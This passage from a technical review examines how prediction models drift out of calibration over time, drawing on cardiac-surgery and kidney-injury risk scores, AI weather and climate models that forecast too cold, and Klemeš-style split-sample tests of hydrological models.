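| Live birth | 1,607 | 0.762, 0.712 | 59% of cycles given over 50% led to a birth | about 45% did |

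### How little 36 events can rule out

The slopes in the study of older adults are both close to 1, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had no significant miscalibration in later patients. But only 36 of those 172 patients (20.9%) had the outcome. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 5, so it could easily have been anywhere from 26 to 46. The test therefore can't distinguish an accurate model from one whose forecasts are a quarter too high overall.

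The slope is even less certain. Its standard error is roughly

1/√(n × v × s²)

where n is the number of patients, v is the average of p(1 − p) over their forecasts, and s² is the variance of the forecast log-odds, with each patient weighted by p(1 − p). Suppose the model is calibrated, has the reported AUC, and its log-odds follow a normal curve both among patients with the outcome and among those without. Then v is about 0.124 and s² about 1.30. With 172 patients the standard error is 0.19, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 1.31.

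That range includes 0.60, the slope in the earlier made-up example where one group's risk had fallen by a third and another's had more than doubled. Estimating the slope to within 0.1 would take about 2,400 patients and 500 events.

The published interval for the slope, 0.79 to 1.09, is less than half as wide as this calculation gives. The calibration intercept, which measures whether forecasts are too high or too low overall on the log-odds scale, has a similar problem. Its published interval extends 0.24 on either side of the estimate, but the standard formula gives at least about 0.30 for 172 patients, even if every patient had a risk of 50%, the most informative case.

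The Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, coded 1 or 0) is also inconsistent with the other figures. It was 0.168 in the later patients, but forecasting 20.9% for everyone would have scored 0.165, and a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.82 should score about 0.12. These figures are unlikely to all be right, so the slope of 0.94 is very weak evidence that the model stayed calibrated.

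The later patients may not have been entirely new to the model either. The researchers report keeping them out of its development, but they also describe choosing the seven inputs using a random 70% of all patients, which would include about 120 of the 172 later patients. Unless they repeated that step for the temporal test, they chose the inputs using data from most of the test patients.

Other small studies have the same problem. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for early prediction*, a study of irregular heartbeat after heart surgery, the slope was 1.08 in internal validation and 1.40 in 184 later patients. Only about 39 of those later patients had the condition, so the slope's standard error is roughly 0.3. The true value could well be 1, which makes the 1.40 weak evidence that the later forecasts had become too cautious. *Development and internal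 validation of a prediction model for hypoxic hepatitis*, about a liver complication of heart surgery, reports a slope of 1.22 based on 18 later cases. The model's AUC was higher in the later patients (0.955) than in those used for fitting (0.884), probably by luck.

Even a correctly calculated confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty, because it treats the test period as typical. In *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration*, Jewson (2018) fitted corrections to temperature forecasts for London's Heathrow airport on one half of 2002 and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. The scores from one half fell outside the confidence intervals from the other. Jewson concluded that the intervals were probably too narrow because they assumed stable conditions, although the two halves also covered different seasons.

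### A pass, a failure and a change in follow-up

Lu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They set aside the latest 290 patients, then randomly divided the other 676 into a fitting set and a holdout of 202. They tested the same model on both the holdout and the later patients, so differences in the fitting data can't explain the results.

They used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It groups patients by forecast and adds up the squared gaps between forecast and observed numbers, scaled by the gaps expected from chance. A calibrated model scores about 8 on average, and a score above 15.5 fails at the usual 5% level. The model scored 14.2 on the random holdout and 29.8 on the later patients.

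The contrast between passing and failing is partly due to sample size, because the same miscalibration produces a higher score in a larger group. If the later patients had only the miscalibration that the random holdout suggests, a group of 290 would be expected to score about 17, which already fails. The actual score of 29.8 suggests that calibration did get worse, but the random holdout passed only narrowly. The fall in AUC from 0.724 to 0.663 could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 0.06.

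Lu and colleagues suggest that patients, treatments or nursing may have changed slightly over time. But their study ran for only six months, from August 2024 to January 2025, which is too short to identify a slow trend. A seasonal difference or an unusual few weeks would explain the result equally well.

Calibration can also fail over a short interval without any obvious change in the patients. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a finished model on 152 later patients. None of the model's six inputs differed significantly between the earlier and later patients, and its AUC was a strong 0.88. But the calibration slope was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.79, and the intercept was −1.23, so the forecasts were too extreme and too high. The share of patients with severe thirst had fallen only from 55% to 51%, which would shift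 the log-odds by about −0.17, so the change in base rate explains very little of the error. Either the relation between the inputs and thirst had changed, or the model was overconfident from the start.

The live-birth study has far more data. Fu and colleagues fitted their temporal model on 6,166 treatment cycles from 2019 to 2022 and tested it on 1,607 from January 2023 to June 2024. Its AUC was 0.712, compared with 0.762 in the random test. A shortage of fitting data can't explain the drop, because the model in the random test was fitted on fewer cycles (5,441).

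They report that the later forecasts remained well calibrated, but their other figures suggest otherwise. The model correctly identified 61% of the later cycles that led to a birth and 70% of those that did not. If they used a threshold of 50%, as in the random test, the model gave about 625 cycles a greater than 50% chance of leading to a birth. About 281 of these (45%) did, so the forecasts for this group were at least five percentage points too high on average. In the random holdout, 59% of such cycles led to a birth.

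This miscalibration may reflect incomplete follow-up rather than any real change in fertility treatment. The outcome includes births from frozen embryos used months or years after the original treatment, and the latest cycles had less time for such births to happen. The researchers counted cycles with unused embryos as having no birth. The recorded rate fell from 36.2% in the fitting period to 28.7% in the test period, and some of that fall may be due to births that had not yet happened. A temporal holdout is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it always contains the newest cases.

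*Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem. The researchers first planned to order clinical trials by start date, but their data included only trials that had ended. Among recently started trials, only the short ones had finished, so the test set would have contained too many short, small trials. They ordered the trials by completion date instead, which made the fitting and test sets more alike.

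The IVF comparison may also contain near-duplicates. About a third of the cycles were a woman's second or later attempt, and the data had no patient identifier to link them. A random split would often put one woman's cycles in both the fitting and test sets, which could make the random result look too good. The temporal split reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it, since a woman treated in 2022 may have returned in 2023. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found extensive overlap of this kind, with 75% of the loans and 64% of the learners in its datasets having records on both sides of a split by time. A clinic that will mostly see returning patients may want such overlap in its test, but one that will mostly see new patients needs to hold out whole patients as well as later dates.

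## Fixed models followed into later years: surgery, kidney injury and weather

Slow drift takes years to show, and many of the later test sets in the previous section covered only days or months. Better evidence comes from fixed models that researchers kept testing on new cases, sometimes for a decade or more.

### EuroSCORE and British heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after a heart operation. A surgeon enters the patient's age, other illnesses, the state of the heart and the type of operation, and a logistic regression turns these into a probability. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers used data that hospitals in eight European countries gathered from 13,302 patients between September and December 1995.

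Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe how the score performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The ratios in the last row are calculated from their figures.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
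| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The forecasts were already too high in 2001, when the data behind them were more than five years old. Those data came from eight countries, so differences between places may also explain some of the initial error. The ratio halved over the next ten years.

The average forecast rose because surgeons operated on older patients and did fewer simple bypass operations, while fewer patients died because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The score did not account for better care, so a patient with given risk factors received the same forecast in 2011 as in 2001. The fall in deaths alone would have lowered the ratio from 0.73 to 0.50, and the rise in forecasts alone would have lowered it to 0.54.

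The raw death rate therefore understates the drift. If care had stayed the same, and the score was right about how much riskier the new patients were, mortality would have risen in step with the forecasts, from 4.1% to about 5.6%. It was 2.8%, so the risk for a comparable patient had fallen by about half, while the raw rate fell by only a third. (Some of the rise in forecasts may reflect better record-keeping. British hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates became public in 2005, which gave surgeons a reason to write down every risk factor.)

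None of this showed in the ranking of patients. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no systematic decline.

Jones, Loubani and colleagues (2021), in *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, give yearly figures for patients over 70, which extend the record to 2016.

| Year | Aged 70–79: forecast, observed | Ratio | Aged 80 and over: forecast, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
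| 2002/03 | 7.9%, 5.1% | 0.65 | 14.2%, 8.9% | 0.63 |
| 2005/06 | 8.9%, 4.7% | 0.53 | 14.7%, 7.3% | 0.50 |
| 2008/09 | 9.7%, 4.8% | 0.49 | 14.5%, 7.5% | 0.52 |
| 2011/12 | 9.9%, 4.2% | 0.42 | 15.2%, 6.0% | 0.39 |
| 2015/16 | 10.6%, 3.0% | 0.28 | 15.0%, 4.4% | 0.29 |

The forecasts hardly rose for patients over 80, so nearly all of the decline in their ratio came from falling mortality. For patients in their seventies, rising forecasts and falling mortality both contributed. The drift was persistent but uneven, and a comparison of only 2005/06 with 2008/09 would have shown no decline in the older group.

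By 2016 the score forecast more than three deaths for each one that occurred. A surgeon who quoted it to an 85-year-old might have put them off an operation that was much safer than the score suggested. The score would also have been useless for judging hospitals. The national ratio of actual to forecast deaths was 0.29, so a hospital where patients died at twice the national rate would have had a ratio of 0.58 and appeared to be doing far better than expected.

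Jones and colleagues explain that this is why the national audit kept recalibrating the score. Their figures also show that one correction would not have been enough. If the auditors had scaled the forecasts for patients in their seventies to match the deaths of 2010/11 and then stopped, the forecasts would have been about 6% too high the next year and 59% too high five years later.

Scaling every forecast by the same amount also assumes that every kind of patient benefited equally. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, compared a fixed model with ones whose coefficients could change over time. Some risk factors, including poor function of the left ventricle and surgery on the thoracic aorta, came to add less risk than the fixed model assigned them. They concluded that surgeons need a model that is either refitted regularly or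 updates itself.

### A score that was wrong from the first year

EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012, and a EuroSCORE 3 now exists, according to the review *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*. Results from a hospital in Bogotá, 2,600 metres above sea level, contrast with the British record. In *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) applied EuroSCORE II to 1,486 operations there between January 2019 and February 2026. The average predicted mortality was 3.1%, but 7.9% of patients died, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 2.50.

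The yearly ratios from 2019 to 2025 were 1.89, 2.08, 2.41, 4.33, 2.86, 2.71 and 2.11. The forecasts were much too low every year, but the error did not grow steadily and showed no significant trend (p = 0.42).

The score had never suited this hospital. The ratio was already about 2.1 from 2019 to 2021, and it was 2.97 from 2022 onwards. An analyst who tested the score only on the later patients could easily have concluded that it had gone out of date. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the poor fit, including the altitude, delays in reaching surgery, local care, and the fact that 82% of the operations were not planned admissions, but they cannot separate the effects of these factors.

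A stable error is easier to correct than a growing one. The calibration slope was 1.04, so the forecasts were too low by about the same amount on the log-odds scale for patients at low and high risk. The researchers estimated a single correction from the 2019–2021 patients and added it to everyone's log-odds, which cut the ratio for the later patients from 2.97 to 1.33. There were only 58 deaths in the earlier period and 59 in the later one, so the remaining error could be due to chance.

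However, the Bogotá data include only 117 deaths, so the lack of a significant trend is limited evidence against drift. The data are compatible with anything from a fall in the ratio of about 6% a year to a rise of about 15%. They barely exclude a fall as fast as the British one, which was about 7% a year, and they don't exclude a much faster rise.

An outdated model can also look well calibrated, as it did for some patients at the same hospital. A simplified version of the original EuroSCORE, which adds up points and reads the total as a percentage, had a ratio of 1.50 overall, but 1.03 for patients who had only a bypass and 1.00 for those who had only an aortic valve replacement. Rodríguez-Lima and colleagues suspect that the old score's overestimation of risk under modern care was partly offset by the hospital's higher mortality compared with the European hospitals that supplied the score's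 data. If the hospital reduced its mortality, the old score would start to look worse.

### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

EuroSCORE is one model, and its developers fitted it on data from other hospitals, mostly in other countries. A cleaner test is to fit several types of model on the same patients and test them all in the same hospitals in later years. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) did this in US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals nationwide, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They fitted seven models on admissions in 2003 to forecast which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital, then tested each model on every year up to 2012.

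The c-statistic stayed around 0.75, but the share of patients with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk. If forecasts had still averaged 7.7% in the last year, the observed-to-expected ratio would have been 0.81. The patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which could raise a fixed model's forecasts further.

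This drift was too slow for a single hospital to notice from one year to the next. The rate fell by about 0.17 percentage points a year. In a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, that is 17 fewer cases, but the difference between two years' counts has a standard deviation of about 36 from chance alone.

The regression models drifted most. Their overestimation grew over the years, while that of the random forest and the neural network stayed small and fairly stable. These two also remained calibrated over a wider range of probabilities. Davis and colleagues link the growing overestimation to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between model types to changes in how the inputs related to the outcome.

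Regression can resist drift too. Davis's 2017 thesis on the same project, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, also followed models that forecast death within 30 days of admission, and among these a logistic regression with an L2 penalty drifted about as little as the random forest. This may be because the penalty shrinks the regression's coefficients towards zero. Suppose later patients are older, which adds 0.20 to an ordinary regression's forecast on the log-odds scale, but they are also healthier for their age, so the death rate stays at 5%. The ordinary regression now forecasts 6.0%, while a regression with coefficients a third smaller forecasts 5.7%.

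Shrinkage helps in this example because the old relation between age and death no longer holds. If it had held, the penalised regression would have been the less accurate of the two. Hornung and colleagues simulated such a case, and the random forests got worse on later data but the linear models did not. So which type of model loses the least accuracy over time depends on what is changing.

Some calibration drift has little practical effect. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues fitted models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years up to 2021. No model's AUC differed significantly between years. The calibration curves shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. Yet when the researchers weighed correct alerts against false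 alarms at the thresholds doctors would use, they found no significant difference between years.

The shifts may not reflect changes in the patients either. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues identified sepsis and delirium, the two conditions that shifted, from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge, so those labels depended on coding habits. They identified kidney injury from standard clinical criteria. They had already chosen their training years to avoid periods of mislabelling. Sepsis and delirium were also much rarer, with rates of about 1% to 2% compared with 16% and 23% for kidney injury, so their curves were noisier.

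Using a model can also make its forecasts less accurate, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. If doctors treat high-risk patients more intensively because of a forecast, some of the forecast events won't happen, and the model will appear to overestimate risk. This could account for some of EuroSCORE's overestimation, since surgeons were using it throughout.

### Weather forecasts that resemble an older climate

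Several AI weather models produce forecasts that are too cold, even though their builders know the climate is warming. Global warming is also a steadier drift than medical progress, which is hard to forecast.

These models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They use the current state of the atmosphere to forecast its state a few hours later, and repeat the step to forecast further ahead. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, tested two of them on five northern winters, from December 2020 to February 2025. They compared the forecasts with ERA5 over all land except Antarctica and Greenland.

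| Average error | FourCastNet (trained on 1979–2015) | Pangu (trained on 1979–2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Two days ahead | −0.35 °C | −0.26 °C |
| Nine days ahead | −0.45 °C | −0.07 °C |
| Nine days ahead, hottest tenth | −0.91 °C | −0.34 °C |
| Nine days ahead, coldest tenth | about 0 | +0.12 °C |

To gauge these errors, the researchers looked for the five-year span in ERA5 that best matched the forecasts. It was generally 15 to 20 years earlier than the winters being forecast, and earlier still in the eastern United States. Repeating the temperatures from nine days before gave the right climate, although it is much less accurate for any particular day.

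Pangu's average error at nine days was only −0.07 °C because its forecasts for Asia, which were not too cold, offset colder errors elsewhere. A global average can hide errors that cancel, as can a random holdout that pools early and late years.

Landsberg and Barnes attribute the large error in the hottest tenth to a shortage of hot examples. In the training data, temperatures at least as cold as the coldest tenth of recent winters are two to three times as common as temperatures at least as hot as the hottest tenth. That is plausible, but another possible explanation for the errors in the two tails is that forecasts nine days ahead often vary less than the real weather, because predicting near typical values minimizes average error when the outcome is uncertain. For FourCastNet, a uniform error of −0.45 °C plus a narrowing of 0.45 °C at each end would give about −0.9 °C in the hottest tenth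 and zero in the coldest, which is what they found. Pangu's figures roughly fit the same pattern.

Two features of the test also make it hard to say how much of the cold bias comes from the age of the training data. The forecasts started from the US weather service's estimate of current conditions, but Landsberg and Barnes scored them against ERA5, so any constant difference between the two would count as forecast error. They did not report the models' errors in the training years, so the models may have been too cold from the start, which is the kind of fault the Bogotá score had.

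### The same models in 1955 and 2049

Testing one model in several climates helps to distinguish an error that is the same in every climate from a drift towards the climate of the training years. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran ten-day forecasts from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049 with Pangu and two other models, AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and GraphCast from Google DeepMind. 1955 was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, and the weather for 2049 came from a physics-based simulation about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. The table shows how far the global average temperature drifted over ten days. The figures for Pangu, and for AIFS in 2049, are the published daily rates multiplied by ten.

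| | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | +0.3 °C | about 0 | −0.4 °C |
| GraphCast | +0.3 °C | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu | −0.3 °C | −0.3 °C | −0.7 °C |

AIFS forecasts warm when they start in a climate colder than the training climate and cool when they start in a warmer one, as expected if the model pulls them towards the training climate. Pangu's forecasts fit this pattern less well, because they cooled as fast in 1955 as in 2023. That suggests a constant bias of about −0.3 °C over ten days, mostly over the oceans, plus a further 0.4 °C of cooling in 2049 that could come from the training climate.

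GraphCast's global average error in 2049 was zero only because two regional errors cancelled out. Its forecasts cooled over land, in much the same places as the other two models' forecasts, and warmed strongly over the tropical oceans.

All three models still forecast the weather well. Their typical errors were about the same in 2049 as in 2023, and only somewhat larger in 1955. The errors can stay this similar despite the cold bias because the bias barely changes the usual score, the root mean squared error. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 3 °C, a bias of 0.4 °C raises the root mean squared error only from 3.00 to 3.03 °C.

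The 2049 results call for some caution because nobody can check them against real weather. The simulation uses ECMWF's physics-based model, which also produced data used to fine-tune both AIFS and GraphCast. Rackow and colleagues think this may explain why AIFS did even better in the first two days of the 2049 forecasts than in 2023.

Newer models show a similar tendency. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of AI and physics-based weather models, found that temperatures at the height with about half the atmosphere's mass below it fell during most of the AI forecasts. The German weather service's model, the only AI model whose training wasn't based on ERA5, had a stable bias. One exception can't show that the training data cause the cooling, but developers could test whether they do.

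### A gap in the middle of the record

Landsberg and Barnes also examined ACE2, an AI climate model that simulates decades of weather from given ocean temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Its training data covered 1940–1995, 2011–2019 and 2021–2022. The data excluded 1996–2010 but included colder years before that period and warmer years after it.

Holding out a middle block like this tests interpolation between climates the model was trained on, so passing would be weak evidence of how well it will perform in the future. Failing is more serious, because conditions warmer than any in the training data can't explain it.

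ACE2 failed, with northern winters that were on average 0.35 °C too cold over land and again resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. A likely reason is that its training data came mostly from before the gap, with 56 years from before it and only 11 from after. The average training year was about 1975, some 28 years before the middle of the gap.

The pattern of the errors supports this explanation better than their average does. The errors were largest in North America, Europe and Russia, where winters have warmed fastest. They were larger on the coldest days than on the hottest, and the coldest days have warmed more over much of the Northern Hemisphere. They were smaller in summer, which has warmed less. A constant fault would not obviously produce errors that follow the pattern of warming so closely.

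Supplying the carbon dioxide level did not prevent the error, and it can introduce another problem. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models trained only on 1979–2014, with 2015–2024 as a temporal holdout. It barred carbon dioxide as an input because the level rises steadily, so a model can use it to identify the date and memorise when particular events happened, such as a major El Niño. This would improve the model's score on a random holdout but would not help it predict future years. Some of the models underestimated the warming over the whole period, even though they were given the actual ocean temperatures for every year.

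### Wind in northern Norway

Not every test finds a decline after training. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in error between training years and later ones. They compared measurements at 12 weather stations with forecasts up to three days ahead from GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, a newer model than the one in the temperature study.

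But they measured wind speed, so their result doesn't contradict the cold bias. A model can put a storm in the right place with the right strength even if the air is half a degree too cold. The root mean squared error they tested was also about 2.9 metres per second, and a small bias would hardly change it. Much of that error probably comes from fjords and mountains too small for a global model to represent. ECMWF's physics-based forecast, HRES, has no training period to go out of date, yet it underestimated the wind by 1.21 metres per second on average, compared with 0.85 for FourCastNet 3 and 1.26 for GraphCast.

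The year-by-year comparison with HRES is less clear-cut than the overall result. FourCastNet 3's error exceeded that of HRES by 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second in 2016 and 2017, and by 0.07 to 0.11 in each year from 2018 to 2022. Since FourCastNet 3's training data end in 2016, the wider gap could reflect a small loss of accuracy on new years. But ECMWF also upgrades HRES over time, which would widen the gap without any change in the AI model. The gap also did not keep growing after 2018, whereas steady drift would have continued to widen it.

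*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) similarly reports no evidence that AI weather models forecast the start of the Indian monsoon significantly better in their training years than in test years. The researchers also held out 1965–1978, before the models' training data begin. This avoids any overlap with training but tests the models on an older climate than the one farmers need forecasts for. Scores from those years had also helped the researchers choose which models to use, so the test data weren't completely untouched.

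### From average error to calibration

Calibration depends on the width of a probabilistic forecast as well as its average temperature error, and the width affects how much a bias matters. Suppose 90% intervals are the right width for the ordinary random errors but are centred 0.45 °C too low, which was FourCastNet's bias at nine days. The random errors in this made-up table are normally distributed.

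| Forecast | Standard deviation of random errors | Too warm for the interval | Too cold for the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One place, one day, long range | 4.5 °C | 6.1% | 4.1% | 89.8% |
| One place, one day, short range | 1.5 °C | 8.9% | 2.6% | 88.5% |
| Average of a region over a winter | 0.3 °C | 44.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% |

For single days, the intervals have nearly the right coverage, and the bias shows only in the imbalance between warm and cold misses. Averaging over a region and a season removes most of the random error but none of the bias, so intervals for the average contain the true value far less often than they should.

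Meteorologists usually produce probabilities by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. They compare the ensemble's spread with the error of its average. The ratio of spread to error should ideally be 1, and a lower ratio means the ensemble is too narrow. They also sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the real value falls among them. Every position should be equally common. *Xaurora* (2026) explains that in a chart of these positions, a U shape means the ensemble is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a tilt means it is biased. *Vernier* (2026) gives an example of a tilt from an ensemble whose temperatures were 0.13 °C too low.

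By these measures, recent AI ensembles do well at individual places. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), between 4.6% and 5.2% of real values fell in the two outermost positions in ten-day forecasts, compared with 4% for a calibrated ensemble. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) tested a successor to ACE2 on forecasts for 2020. The successor's ratio of spread to error was within 4% of 1 for every variable from the third day onwards. But a single year can't show whether calibration declines as a model ages. If the developers kept ACE2's training years, which include 2019 and 2021 but not 2020, the test year was also another gap in the middle of the training record.

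The spread of an AI ensemble may also fail to reflect the extra uncertainty of later years. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated runs of five AI climate models differed from one another in monthly land temperature. The variance was nearly the same in the training years (2.37 squared degrees) and in 2015–2024 (2.29). If a model's average drifts while its spread stays the same, the real temperature will fall outside its range more often. Landsberg and colleagues also found that the combined spread of the AI models was too narrow compared with ERA5, while that of a group of physics-based models was too wide and further from calibrated. But they made that comparison on 1979–2014, the AI models' training years, and first removed each model's average error at every location, so it leaves out any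 cold bias that appeared later.

Large-scale averages are a harder test even without a long-term trend. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) turned several AI models that give a single forecast into ensembles by randomly altering their internal parameters, and tested them on 112 starting dates in 2023 and 2024. The spread stayed calibrated at individual grid points but not for the average over the whole map. Ten days ahead, the ratio of spread to error for that average was 3.2 for an altered GraphCast and 2.5 for an altered AIFS, both far too wide, and 0.66 for another altered model, which was too narrow. Three AI models designed as ensembles avoided the very high ratios, but at least one had a ratio of 0.66 or lower.

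## Tests that hold out a contrasting climate

A temporal holdout tests a model on the latest years, but those years may resemble the past more than the future will. At the steadily warming weather station in the earlier example, the last ten years of the record average 0.4 °C warmer than the first thirty. An engineer planning a reservoir may need river flows for a decade that begins 40 years after the record ends. If the trend continues, that decade will be 1.3 °C warmer than the record's average, and a model that predicted flows well in the holdout could predict them poorly then.

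The analyst can instead choose test periods by how much they differ from the fitting period, whatever their dates. A drought in the 1940s may represent a drier 2060s better than the last five years do. A model fitted on the 1990s may then be tested on the 1940s, which breaks the time order that Dawid insisted on. This is acceptable because the aim is to find out whether the model still works when conditions change, not to reconstruct what a forecaster could have known.

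### Klemeš's four tests

Hydrologists developed most of these tests for models that simulate river flow from rainfall. The inputs are daily rainfall and potential evaporation (the water that would evaporate if the ground never dried out) over the catchment, the land that drains into the river. Simple versions treat the catchment as a few leaky buckets. They have perhaps four to fifteen parameters, such as the amount of water the soil can hold, and the analyst chooses values that make the simulated flow match the measured flow.

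Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that the test should depend on how hard the model's job will be. His scheme has four levels:

| | Similar climate | Different climate |
|---|---|---|
| Same catchment | Split-sample test: fit on one period, test on another | Differential split-sample test: fit on one climate, test on a contrasting one |
| Catchment without flow records | Proxy-basin test: fit on one catchment, test on a neighbour | Proxy-basin differential test: change the catchment and the climate together |

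The differential split-sample test works as follows.

1. Find stretches of the record that differ in some feature of the climate, such as the wettest and driest decades.
2. If the model will have to simulate a drier future, fit it on the wet years and test it on the dry ones. For a wetter future, do the reverse.
3. Compare the errors with those from a test in which the climate hardly changed.

In a made-up catchment, 1,000 mm of rain falls each year in a wet decade, and 200 mm of it reaches the river. In a dry decade, 850 mm falls each year but only 110 mm reaches the river, because soil and plants take up water first. A crude model assumes that a fixed fraction of the rain becomes flow. Fitted on the wet decade, it uses 20% and simulates 170 mm for the dry one, which is 55% too high. Fitted on the dry decade, it uses 12.9% and simulates 129 mm for the wet one, which is 35% too low. Fitted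 on both decades together, it simulates too little flow for the wet decade and too much for the dry one, but the total is correct because the errors cancel.

Klemeš wrote that the scheme contained no original ideas, and that passing all its tests was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. One reason a model can pass and still be inadequate is that the record may not contain enough contrast. *Crash tests for hydrological models* (Andréassian, 2009) applied all four tests to a four-parameter model called GR4J on 600 French catchments. The score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than always giving the average flow. The median was 0.80 in the split-sample test and 0.79 in the differential one, so changing the climate made almost no difference. Moving to another catchment lowered it to 0.55.

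The French result may mean that the model predicts flow well in a changed climate, or that the contrasting periods were not very different. A problem could also have gone undetected, because the score gives little weight to errors in average flow where flows vary a lot.

### Every pair of decades in 216 catchments

Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, saw two weaknesses in the differential test. The analyst must choose in advance which feature of the climate matters, and most records contain only two or three contrasting periods. They therefore tested every pair of non-overlapping ten-year periods and sorted the results by climate afterwards. They chose southeast Australia for its highly variable climate and ran three models on 216 catchments, most with records from 1974 to 2006. Each model went through about 27,000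 tests, an average of 125 per catchment.

They compared the error in each test decade with the error of the same model fitted directly to that decade. This excludes error that the model would have had anyway. The table shows how much larger the error became in the median test.

| Model | Similar rainfall in both decades | Fitting decade about 15% wetter |
|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 18% | 40% |
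| SIMHYD | 20% | 30% |

For GR4J and SIMHYD, more than half of the loss appeared even without a contrast in rainfall. An ordinary split-sample test would have missed the rest. Moving from dry years to wet ones caused a smaller loss than moving from wet to dry. Differences in temperature and potential evaporation had no comparable effect on this score, probably because water, not heat, limits evaporation in these catchments.

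Models fitted on wetter decades consistently overestimated average flow, and models fitted on drier decades underestimated it, as in the made-up catchment. When rainfall differed by 10% to 20% and potential evaporation by 1% to 2%, the simulated average flow was typically wrong by about 20%.

Coron and colleagues did not test prediction intervals, but an error of this size would make them unreliable. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals for yearly flow are the right width for random errors with a standard deviation of 15%. If the forecasts are also 20% too high, the intervals cover only 62% of outcomes.

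Rainfall may not be the only cause of the errors. In most of the catchments the 1980s were wet and the end of the record was much drier, so many of the wet-to-dry tests also ran forward in time. Coron and colleagues acknowledge that changes in land use or flow measurement could have added to the errors. A contrast test that uses only one long dry spell cannot separate the effect of dryness from the effects of other changes over time.

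The results also differed greatly between catchments. On the Rose River, the simulations were about equally good whichever decade supplied the parameters. On Pranjip Creek, they ranged from far too much water to far too little, almost exactly in order of how wet the fitting decade had been. The researchers could not explain these differences from the features of the catchments, although the worst problems occurred where little of the rain reaches the river. A water manager would therefore have to test the model on the particular catchment.

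### Dry years are harder for every model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *The transferability of hydrological models under nonstationary climatic conditions*, used longer records from fewer places. They took 30 Australian catchments with at least 60 years of data and picked up to two wet and two dry periods in each, all at least five years long. Rainfall was 10% to 47% above the long-term average in the wet periods and 10% to 28% below it in the dry ones. They fitted two models to each period and tested them on the other three. The table gives the average water-balance error as a percentage of observed flow.

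| Fitted on | Tested on | SIMHYD | DWBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet years | Wet years | 17% | 19% |
| Dry years | Wet years | 21% | 23% |
| Dry years | Dry years | 24% | 27% |
| Wet years | Dry years | 29% | 36% |

For a SIMHYD model fitted on wet years, the error rises from 17% in other wet years to 29% in dry ones. A model fitted on dry years has an error of 24% in other dry years. Seven of the 12 points therefore arise because dry years are harder to simulate, and five because the model was fitted on wet years. For DWBM, eight points come from the difficulty of dry years and nine from fitting on wet ones. Li and colleagues point out that in dry years floods are smaller, less of the rain runs off, and measurement errors are larger relative to the flow.

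They recommend fitting on dry years to simulate a dry future and on wet years to simulate a wet one. In their results, this reduces error by five to nine points for dry periods and by four points for wet ones. The method helps only if the record contains years like the ones to come, and it leaves less data for fitting.

### Is the model at fault, or the fitting?

Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016) argue in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* that a model can fail a differential test even if its equations can represent a changed climate. The test examines only the parameters that scored best in the fitting period. Other parameters might score almost as well there and much better in the held-out drought. Hydrologists nevertheless often conclude from a failure that the equations cannot represent the change.

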